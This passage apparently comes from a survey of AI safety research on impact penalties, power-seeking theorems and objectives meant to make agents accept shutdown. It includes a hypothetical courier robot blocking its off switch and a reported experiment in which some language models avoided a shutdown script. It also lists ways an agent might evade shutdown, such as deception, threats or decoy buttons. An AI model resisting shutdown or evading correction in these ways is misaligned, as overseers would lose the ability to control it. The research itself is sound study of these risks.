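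One reply is that building a powerful helper greatly changes what the agent can do, so the agent would be penalized for building it. This would stop a clumsy agent, but a cleverer one could look for a way to build the helper with little effect on its own auxiliary goals, and it would be penalized only while building. The gridworld and SafeLife results don't show whether the penalty would prevent this, because agents there had no way to build a helper.

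Researchers also only partly understand why random auxiliary goals work. If most goals depend on the same things, any goal should work, and one was enough in SafeLife. But four or eight goals worked worse than one there, whereas more goals had helped in the earlier grids. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no explanation. When they took the auxiliary goal directly from a shrunken image of the game, without the learned compression, it worked well in one task and did little in the others.

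AUP scales to large environments more easily than relative reachability does. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in SafeLife because it has billions of states. AUP needs only one learned value function per goal. Both methods still need a sensible "do nothing" action, which some environments lack.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that these methods protect the agent's own options. More memory or computing power wouldn't answer this objection. Protecting the agent's options often protects people too, since they usually can't restore a vase that the robot can't restore. But suppose the courier robot parks across a corridor or pushes the chair in front of the off switch. If it can move away or pull the chair back, it can reach every state as easily as before, so relative reachability with γ = 1 gives no penalty,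 even though nobody else can get past the robot or reach the switch. The paper therefore limits harm to others first and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit, which requires a way to recognise harm to others.

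## Whether the form of the utility function decides if agents seek power

The courier gets more reward on average if it pushes a chair in front of its off switch. Many researchers expect capable agents to have incentives like this whatever their goals, because few goals become easier to achieve once someone switches the agent off. They call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals find the same means useful, such as staying on and gathering resources. How far it holds depends partly on what the agent's utility function can take as input.

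### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

One argument for expecting agents to be dangerous starts from coherence. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry. A trader can take it through all three swaps, leaving it with the apple it started with and three pennies fewer. A very capable agent presumably wouldn't let itself be exploited like this, so it should act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The argument's last step is that such agents are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong.

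Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected to the last step. The objection goes like this:

1. Whatever an agent does, its behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Take the agent's policy, and award a point whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes after the history so far. No other behaviour earns more.
2. Some behaviour isn't aimed at any goal. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A".
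3. An agent can therefore maximise expected utility without pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense.
4. The familiar dangers, such as grabbing resources and resisting shutdown, come from pursuing goals, so coherence alone doesn't imply them.

The first step needs a small correction if runs can end. Suppose the policy would walk the robot off a ledge at step ten. The robot could depart from the policy once, at step nine, to avoid the fall, and then collect points for following it on every later step. The utility function therefore has to award nothing after the first departure. Otherwise even a function written to describe pointless behaviour would reward survival. Shah's robot just twitches, but a robot that tried to twitch as *often* as possible could be dangerous for the same reason, since it would have to protect itself and its power supply.

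Coherence rules out more behaviour if utility can depend only on the present state. An agent that cares only about the fruit and money it holds clearly loses out if it pays to make a series of trades that leaves it with the fruit it started with. But an agent whose utility depends on whole histories may simply like trading in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and who hasn't been cheated by the airline if they wanted to visit Paris for a while.

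Shah's narrow conclusion holds up. A courier that always blocks its switch and one that never touches the chair are equally coherent, so anyone who expects the first kind needs a reason beyond coherence. Shah thought such reasons might well exist. People are unlikely to build twitching robots on purpose, and a utility function that somebody has written down must be fairly simple, which makes goal-directed behaviour much more likely.

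### Counting utility functions

Even if coherence permits every kind of behaviour, most utility functions might still favour one kind. Alexander Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, developed a way to count them. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man dies to a ghost if he goes left, and can end up with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Take a utility function that assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings, and shuffle the values. The results are the function's permuted variants:

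| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Two thirds of the variants favour staying alive, even without the assumption that Pac-Man likes fruit. In general, if one choice leads to a single outcome and another can lead to any of n different ones, at least n out of every n + 1 variants favour the second choice or are indifferent. This is because, for each variant that ranks the single outcome first, swapping that outcome's value with the value of each of the n others in turn gives n variants that favour the second choice.

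In 2021, Turner and others used this kind of counting to prove that optimal policies in Markov decision processes tend to seek power. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their definition. The power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible reward functions, of [best return from s − reward in s]

This measures how well an agent could do from s if it might have any of those goals. Models usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. That state offers fewer options than almost any other, so the agent does better by avoiding it under most permuted rewards.

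Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that are far from optimal. The agent only has to be "retargetable", which means that shuffling the utilities can redirect its choices from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. A Pac-Man that walks into the ghost regardless of its utility function is not retargetable. Neither is an agent that can't learn to reach the other outcomes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of item rewards would have made it leave. Turner and Tadepalli argue, without running an experiment, that better algorithms are more retargetable and will therefore have a stronger tendency to choose outcomes from the larger set.

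Chess programs show a related effect. Even if a program scores positions at random, deeper search beats shallower search. A branch with more continuations is more likely to contain an extreme score, so the program tends to choose positions that keep many moves open.

### The pixel example

Another of Turner's examples shows how much the result depends on the class of utility functions. An agent watches a black-and-white image for 50 steps and must flip one pixel at each. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning the image freezes and its later choices change nothing. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control to the end. Suppose the image has four pixels, all white at the start.

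In the first case, utility depends on the observation history, which is the whole sequence of images. An agent that flips pixel 1 dies and can produce only one sequence. An agent that flips pixel 2 has four choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, and different choices always give different sequences, so it can produce 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) sequences. At most about one in 3 × 10²⁹ variants of the utility function therefore strictly favours dying.

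In another version of the example, the agent earns a reward at each step that depends on the state, which records the image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays forever in the state it reaches at step 50 and maximises its long-run average reward, so only that final state matters. Death leads to one final state. Survival leads to eight, because the agent flips exactly one pixel per step and the number of black pixels after 50 steps is therefore always even. Turner counted sixteen, one for every possible image. The guaranteed share of variants that favour survival or are indifferent is therefore 8/9, not 16/17.

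Finally, the tendency disappears if the utility depends on the agent's actions as well as the images. A dead agent still picks a pixel at every step. Its picks don't affect the image, but they are part of the history, so there are 4⁴⁹ possible histories after pixel 1, the same number as after pixel 2. Pairing each history after pixel 1 with one after pixel 2 and swapping their values turns any function that favours one first move into a variant that favours the other.

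| Utility depends on | Outcomes after pixel 1 (death) | Outcomes after pixel 2 (control) | Share of variants that favour control or are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of images | 1 | About 3 × 10²⁹ | At least all but one in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| A per-step reward on states | 1 | 8 | At least 89% |
| The sequence of images and actions | About 3 × 10²⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ | Half, ignoring ties |

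The freest class of utility functions produces no tendency to seek power, while the class just below it produces the strongest, because extra freedom can add outcomes for either the living agent or the dead one. Moving from final states to sequences of images multiplies the living agent's possible outcomes and leaves the dead agent with one. Adding actions to the history multiplies the dead agent's outcomes until it has as many as the living agent.

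The per-step tendency looks moderate mainly because the image is small. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, an agent in control can reach about 10¹³³ different final images, so the tendency to survive is overwhelming under per-step rewards too. With observation histories, the number is 10¹⁹⁶.

The classes also depend on what the agent observes, much as whether a process is Markov depends on what its state records. If a corner of the image displayed the agent's latest action, every observation history would include the actions. The tendency would then disappear from the first row of the table, even though the display would give the agent no more control after death.

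In some cases, most variants of a utility function lead the agent to die. Suppose the agent in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of its five actions. If the utility function gives each immediate action its own value, four in five variants rank some other action highest, and the agent dies. If it gives values to final outcomes instead, most variants rank climbing down the ladder highest.

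### What the counts say about safety

Defining utility over actions and observations together isn't necessarily safer, because that class includes every utility function over actions alone or observations alone. The courier's return is a utility function over both, and it still favours blocking the switch.

This class of utility functions is harmless on average only because almost every function in it is an arbitrary list of values, one for each history. The best policy for such a function looks like random twitching, so nobody would have a reason to train an agent to follow it. Such an agent also doesn't accept shutdown in any useful sense. When the agent has four pixels to choose from, about a quarter of the variants lead it to shut itself down on the first step, regardless of whether anyone wants it off.

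The alarming figure for observation histories deserves the same scepticism, because it is a share of the possible utility functions, and designers don't choose those at random. They reward recognisable features, such as parcels delivered or points scored. Most ways of reassigning such rewards among histories produce nonsensical functions that no one would write.

Turner later examined rewards based on a few features. Suppose an agent's reward in a strategy game is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are negative, it learns to discard everything, and shuffling the weights among the resources never changes that. If at least one weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource and has to survive long enough to do so. The tendency to survive therefore depends on which weights designers are likely to choose. They will usually choose some positive ones,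 but counting permutations cannot show that.

The count also treats every variant as equally likely. Suppose instead that each extra bit in a function's description halves its probability. Picking out one of n swaps can take about log₂ n bits, which makes each variant up to n times less likely than the original. The n variants together may then be no more likely than the one function they came from. In that case the count no longer guarantees the tendency, though the tendency may still exist.

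Turner later developed a more basic reservation, that the theorems treat the reward as the agent's goal. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli warn that this is a loose way of speaking. Reward changes a network during training and so affects how it behaves afterwards, but the trained agent needn't aim at reward in new situations. By 2023, Turner thought the pixel result was correct in its narrow claims but practically irrelevant to making AI safe, partly because real policies aren't optimal.

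On the other side, Turner used to argue, with some justification, that it is worth knowing what an optimal policy would do because some learning algorithms provably converge to one. A count could also apply to goals that an agent has formed internally. But that would require working out which internal goals training tends to produce, and the pixel example doesn't involve training.

### Pressure towards goals

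Several replies to Shah accept that coherence alone proves little and look for another reason to expect goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes that a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to model it as maximising some utility. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the world and works out which twitch scores highest. A chess program passes because it is easier to predict its moves by asking what would win the game than by tracing the code by hand.

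Shah answered that the test, if meant as an argument about danger, would also apply to harmless systems. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is to treat it as wanting things, yet they needn't worry about their laptops taking over the world. The test does capture much of what people mean by a goal, but it is less helpful as a warning sign, since anyone who knows a system's behaviour well enough to apply it could probably check for dangerous behaviour directly.

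Grace argues that coherence may make some behaviour more likely even if it is compatible with any behaviour. An outsider can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent did, but the agent may have actual preferences that conflict. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, for a membership with classes they can't attend. The assistant probably wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently, though it could have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

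If an assistant's inconsistent preferences make it wasteful, it may notice and correct itself, its makers may correct it, or a less wasteful competitor may replace it. Grace expects the corrected agent to resemble the old one. If an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes fifteen, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to start preferring one peculiar sequence of trades. It will then be more goal-directed, because it will pursue much the same things with less wasted effort.

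This seems right for agents that already have something like preferences. Grace points out that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. It also has no obvious effect on a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Training may matter more than coherence. In the discussion under Shah's post, one critic objected that an agent could in theory prefer histories full of circular trades, but reinforcement learning would soon remove that preference. Training that grades an agent on later outcomes penalises such trades, just as natural selection does. The reply was that this argument has two parts. The first is a reason to think the agent will care about outcomes, which training can provide but coherence can't. The second is the claim that capable agents that care about outcomes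 will seek power and resist shutdown.

Put that way, the critic and Shah mostly agree. Shah later wrote that deep reinforcement learning was likely, though not certain, to produce strongly goal-directed systems. Many developers also train language models on final results, such as whether an answer is correct.

Still, training on outcomes removes a preference over histories only if acting on it loses reward. Going round in circles wastes moves, so it should disappear, but a habit that doesn't affect the reward may survive. If the reward depends on the history, as it does when the courier has to pass the badge check first, training will teach the agent to care about the history. Some proposals aim to make agents accept shutdown by giving them particular preferences over trajectories, and the training would have to reward those preferences or at least not penalise them.

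### What the theorems leave unproved

Turner and Tadepalli say plainly that their results don't prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world. The agents might share human interests, for example, or might not be retargetable. Thorstad argues that the distance from the theorems to a catastrophe is larger than this suggests, because three claims are easy to run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
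- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Turner and his coauthors use "power" to mean a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so even an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it. Their 2021 theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The argument for catastrophe also needs the claim that optimal agents would take resources from everyone else, which they only conjectured. Money helps with nearly everything, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

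In one objection, Thorstad adds a place called Dreamland to the model. Instead of a single shutdown state, the agent can enter a large network of harmless states that it can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem most permuted rewards favour going in. Either agents would go in, and adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but if many similar states can count as one, we can no longer predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states on each side.

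The dead agent in the pixel example is already in a kind of Dreamland. It can press buttons that do nothing in 4⁴⁹ different sequences, and these sequences cancel the tendency to survive only if the utility function can give each one its own value.

Thorstad also questions whether permutations tell us anything about actual agents. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping those values gives a variant who would rather rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more variants who prefer crime, but it doesn't make the actual person any more likely to have turned out that way. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the paper, similarly argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build agents, so they show at most that building agents takes some judgement.

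These objections show that a count shouldn't be read as a probability, but they give weaker support to the claim that training will give agents decent values. Thorstad points to the moral understanding of language models, and reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model that can state the reasons against an action in a chat won't necessarily act on them when its task rewards the action.

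When the reward is known, the worry about shutdown doesn't depend on counting permuted variants of it. Whoever writes the courier's reward can calculate directly that blocking the switch earns more reward. This calculation covers only one robot and one chair, so it doesn't show how much further a more capable agent would go.

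## Objectives meant to make agents accept shutdown

The courier blocks its off switch because it would lose reward if it were shut down, so a different objective might make it leave the switch alone. Nate Soares, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues described the problem in 2015. They wanted "corrigible" agents, which tolerate attempts to alter them or turn them off, don't deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them.

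Later work often focuses on the shutdown button. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Only rewarding shutdown would fail, because the agent would then press the button itself. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from whether the system and any subagents have actually shut down.

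### Thornley's theorem

Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem has six premises:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent thinks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it expects to follow.
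- Transitivity: the same condition as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: trajectories are equally good if they differ only in whether the agent left the button alone, tried to prevent a press or tried to cause one.

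An agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will therefore reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.

Under the last premise, the agent can't care how it treated the shutdown button. The other five premises let it care about anything in its past, because the prospects it compares are whole trajectories, including its earlier actions.

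Suppose the courier robot gets 20 points for a run if nobody presses the button and 0 if someone does. There is a 30% chance of a press unless the robot prevents it. Preventing it is worth 20 points, while leaving the button alone is worth 14 on average. If the robot also loses 10 points whenever it interferes, prevention is worth 10, so it leaves the button alone. Even a per-step reward can include this penalty, because interfering is an action. The premise therefore excludes some simple objectives as well as elaborate ones.

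Thornley doubts that such an aversion would be reliable. It might be too weak, since a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that patient agents may sacrifice a lot to influence the shutdown button. In one example, an agent gives up 50 discovered facts now so that it can avoid a shutdown and discover 101 later.

The aversion might also be too narrow. An agent trained not to block the shutdown button could still mislead people about its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Training against each trick separately might teach it only to avoid those tricks.

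Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes may likewise care whether it interfered after a request, which violates the last premise. An agent could also accept shutdown without violating that premise, by treating the request as evidence that carrying on would turn out badly.

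In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that the second idea, which others had proposed earlier, seems to require an agent whose goal is already to serve the user. Thorstad thinks agents could fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. That is plausible, but it depends on what training produces, and neither the theorem nor the dog example can show that.

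Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen language models. Partway through a series of maths problems, the models learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. Clear requests evidently matter a great deal, though little was at stake in these tests.

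### Preferences about how things happen

Steven Byrnes made a more general case for such preferences in *Consequentialism & Corrigibility* (2021). An agent with preferences only over future states will use any means to reach the ones it prefers, but an agent with preferences over trajectories can also care about what happens along the way. Byrnes suggested combining a preference for getting the task done with a preference for people remaining in control.

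One objection is that the agent has to learn what "people remaining in control" means, and its concept may fail in unfamiliar situations. The agent might also remove its preference for people remaining in control, or build a successor without it. The preference itself is a reason not to do either, but only if the agent's concept of control covers such cases. Others worry that an agent with this preference would achieve less than one that cares only about results. Shah's argument that any behaviour fits some utility function over histories shows that suitable preferences exist, but it doesn't help anyone specify them.

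Alexander Turner found in 2021 that, in a simple model, no non-trivial utility function satisfies one formal kind of corrigibility. In a simplified version of the argument, people can replace the agent's policy with any other, and the agent must never gain by resisting. People might choose the policy that the agent values least. The agent gains nothing by resisting only if it values that policy as much as the best one, which means it values all policies equally.

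This simplified argument assumes that the agent values only what the new policy achieves. If the agent also puts enough value on accepting the correction, it can accept a bad policy and still prefer good ones.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives to try to make an agent's safety values strong enough that it accepts shutdown. From highest to lowest, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting impact with a version of attainable utility preservation, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart for the higher objectives to dominate, and the task reward is capped, so even a huge bonus for completing the task can't outweigh deference.

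Nayebi's guarantees allow for small errors in learning the objectives and in planning. Ranking the objectives addresses the concern that an aversion might be too weak, but not that it might be too narrow. If the agent's measure of deference overlooks misleading arguments, putting deference first won't prevent them. Because the objectives are combined in a weighted sum, the agent can also still accept a small enough risk to a higher objective in exchange for a gain on a lower one.

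### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Armstrong's indifference methods are meant to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives a correction to its utility that makes shutting down worth as much as carrying on would have been. The correction depends on the history because it has to match what the agent could have expected at that point.

With full compensation, the courier loses nothing by being shut down, so it has no reason to push the chair in front of the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch's cable lies across the courier's route and cutting the cable saves a move, the courier will cut it.

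Thornley and colleagues, drawing on the 2015 paper, explain that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. For example, the courier might carry a fragile parcel up a ladder without considering what would happen if someone switched it off halfway.

In Rubi Hudson's related corrigibility transformation (2025), the agent predicts how much reward it would earn if it could reject a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. This prediction sets its reward for accepting, so it gains nothing by resisting. The predictions have to be accurate, since an agent that could raise its reward by predicting too high would have a reason to do so.

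Hudson tested the method in two small gridworlds, where agents learned the transformed goals and behaved as intended. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) count it among the few proposals with experimental support. Hudson's results don't show whether an agent would keep its off switch in working order when that takes effort.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

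Exact indifference is also fragile. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover 0 to 5 of them in either a short or a long run. Between runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. Thornley proves that if the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the two runs and may try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed to get it.

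Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore gives up completeness. The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which it shuts down after different numbers of steps.

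Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent always prefers a short run with five facts to a short run with four, but chooses at random between either of them and any long run. No scores can represent this, because the long run would need the same score as two short runs with different scores. POST is therefore a bigger departure from ordinary reward than a reward machine, which still gives every run a score.

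Thornley compares these preferences to choosing ice cream. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, with or without chocolate chips, and still always prefer mint with chips to mint without. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also connects incomplete preferences with shutdown, which it models as a special case of an agent assisting a person.

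Incomplete preferences can lead an agent to accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to a plan in this way irrational because it makes a choice depend on what has already happened, but Thornley cares only whether an agent can do it.

### Why a POST agent might allow shutdown

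Thornley argues that an agent wouldn't resist shutdown even if it chose at random between short and long runs. Outside a simple test environment, no action settles exactly when a shutdown will happen, so resisting only makes an early shutdown less likely. A competent agent that doesn't care which of several outcomes it gets won't give anything up to change their probabilities, just as a customer who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias it.

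Thornley calls the resulting property Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it, whatever the two options do to the probabilities of those times. The standard example is an agent that only wants paperclips:

| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
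|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip no matter when the shutdown comes. This works even if the agent doesn't share people's goals. Thornley argues that POST (preferences only between same-length trajectories) should also be easier to train than good values, because it is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts.

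Neutrality doesn't always determine which option an agent should choose. Suppose an agent can earn $1 for its user now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Earning now is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's utility across the possible shutdown times and ignores their probabilities. If every dollar adds the same utility, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

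The same rule can favour resistance. Suppose the paperclip maker would take surviving after resisting as evidence of its own power, and would then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10. Thornley expects such cases to do little harm because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and rarely succeed.

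A neutral agent could also block its shutdown button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down. Helpers are another risk, as they are for side-effect penalties. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an agent to make a helper is to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too. But the agent might also get help from an existing system that nobody trained to be neutral.

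### How DReST trains for random run lengths

Thornley and colleagues train agents towards POST with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent goes through the same small grid many times, collecting coins. It can press a button that delays shutdown and gives it time to reach other coins. In run i of a series, a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable before the adjustment for repetition.

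Suppose λ is 0.9, runs have two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one ten times in a row. On the eleventh run, choosing the long one again multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69.

The reward depends on earlier runs, so it is non-Markovian. Designers usually handle such a reward by giving the agent a memory, but here the agent must not remember its earlier choices, because it would then simply alternate between short and long runs. Without that memory, it can vary the length only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, every optimal policy chooses all the possible lengths equally often and collects as much as it can in a run of each length.

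They measure these two properties separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the distribution of run lengths. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

### From gridworlds to language models

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents, which stored their policies in a table, with 64 runs in each of 2,048 series. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids that they hadn't seen in training. A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which chose between written descriptions of short and long runs. In the table, "ordinary" means trained to collect coins or, for the language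 models, not yet trained with DReST:

| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

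The DReST networks collected a larger share of the available coins than the ordinary networks on new grids, although the ordinary networks did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random helped prevent the DReST networks from memorising particular grids.

Designers of more capable agents may not know m exactly. Thornley and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving out the division by m in a grid with one coin for each run length. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

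Choosing run lengths at random matters only as a means of making agents unwilling to accept lower scores in order to influence shutdown. The newer version tests the language models for this unwillingness with 500 prompts unlike those used in training. In one prompt, a model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a score of 9, so its average score is 6. It can use some of its time to change these chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The average rises to 6.5, although the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

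DReST training reduced the average probability of paying for this influence from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. Training on random choices alone should push these probabilities towards 50%, so the models seem to have learned something closer to Neutrality.

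Still, Neutrality requires an agent never to accept a lower score to influence when it is shut down, and a model that picks its answers according to these probabilities would do so about a quarter of the time. The prompts also state every probability and score, whereas in real work an agent would have to notice for itself that an action affects when it will be shut down.

### What neutrality loses

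Thorstad argues that POST makes agents safer but greatly reduces their performance. In one example on a grid, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five and lets the agent collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A DReST agent presses it half the time and still gets the maximum usefulness score, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. If a short run yields 2 points and a long one 100, the ordinary agent earns 100 and the DReST agent averages 51. Enlarging the grid can make this loss arbitrarily large.

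Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that not paying their taxes will leave them richer whether or not they go to jail for it. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley had already answered an objection of this kind in 2025, using the example of someone who asks for $10 to protect a parked car. The owner makes a mistake by refusing, because they would rather pay and keep the windshield intact than save the money and have it smashed. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

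This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but people may still want the agent to take the longer run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning of the word. They chose it because an agent that always takes the longer run has a preference about when it shuts down. They also expect real-world agents to work normally most of the time, as a person might if they were certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying at any moment. Thorstad's example, in which the agent directly chooses how long it runs, probably overstates the loss for such agents.

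Some loss remains whenever running longer is valuable but the agent would have to give something up to do it. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral courier won't detour to the charger just to keep running, even with twenty parcels waiting. The office would have to reward charging separately.

Ignoring probabilities can also cost the user money. In the investment example, suppose the agent has a 99% chance of being shut down before the $3 arrives. Earning now is worth $1 to the user and investing is worth 3 cents on average, but an agent under Neutrality+ still invests.

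## How well people state history-dependent objectives

A richer language for stating objectives only helps if people can write down what they mean and notice when they haven't. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines don't in general solve the problem of badly designed rewards, though they may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

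Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand LTL. The idea came from a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and nobody pointed it out. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, then used the most revealing questions to test three more groups:

| Participants | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
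|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The students had taken a course that covered LTL, and most of the researchers worked at least partly on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The formulas were short, and most concerned three coloured lights or a toy locomotive. Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, which matters because a designer has to write the objective.

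The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Every writing question drew at least one answer with this mistake. Suppose someone at the office wants the courier never to enter the server room but writes ¬server instead of G ¬server. Without the G ("always"), the formula applies only to the first step. The courier starts in the mailroom, so every trajectory satisfies the formula and the prohibition has no effect. Software wouldn't report an error, because ¬server is a valid formula.

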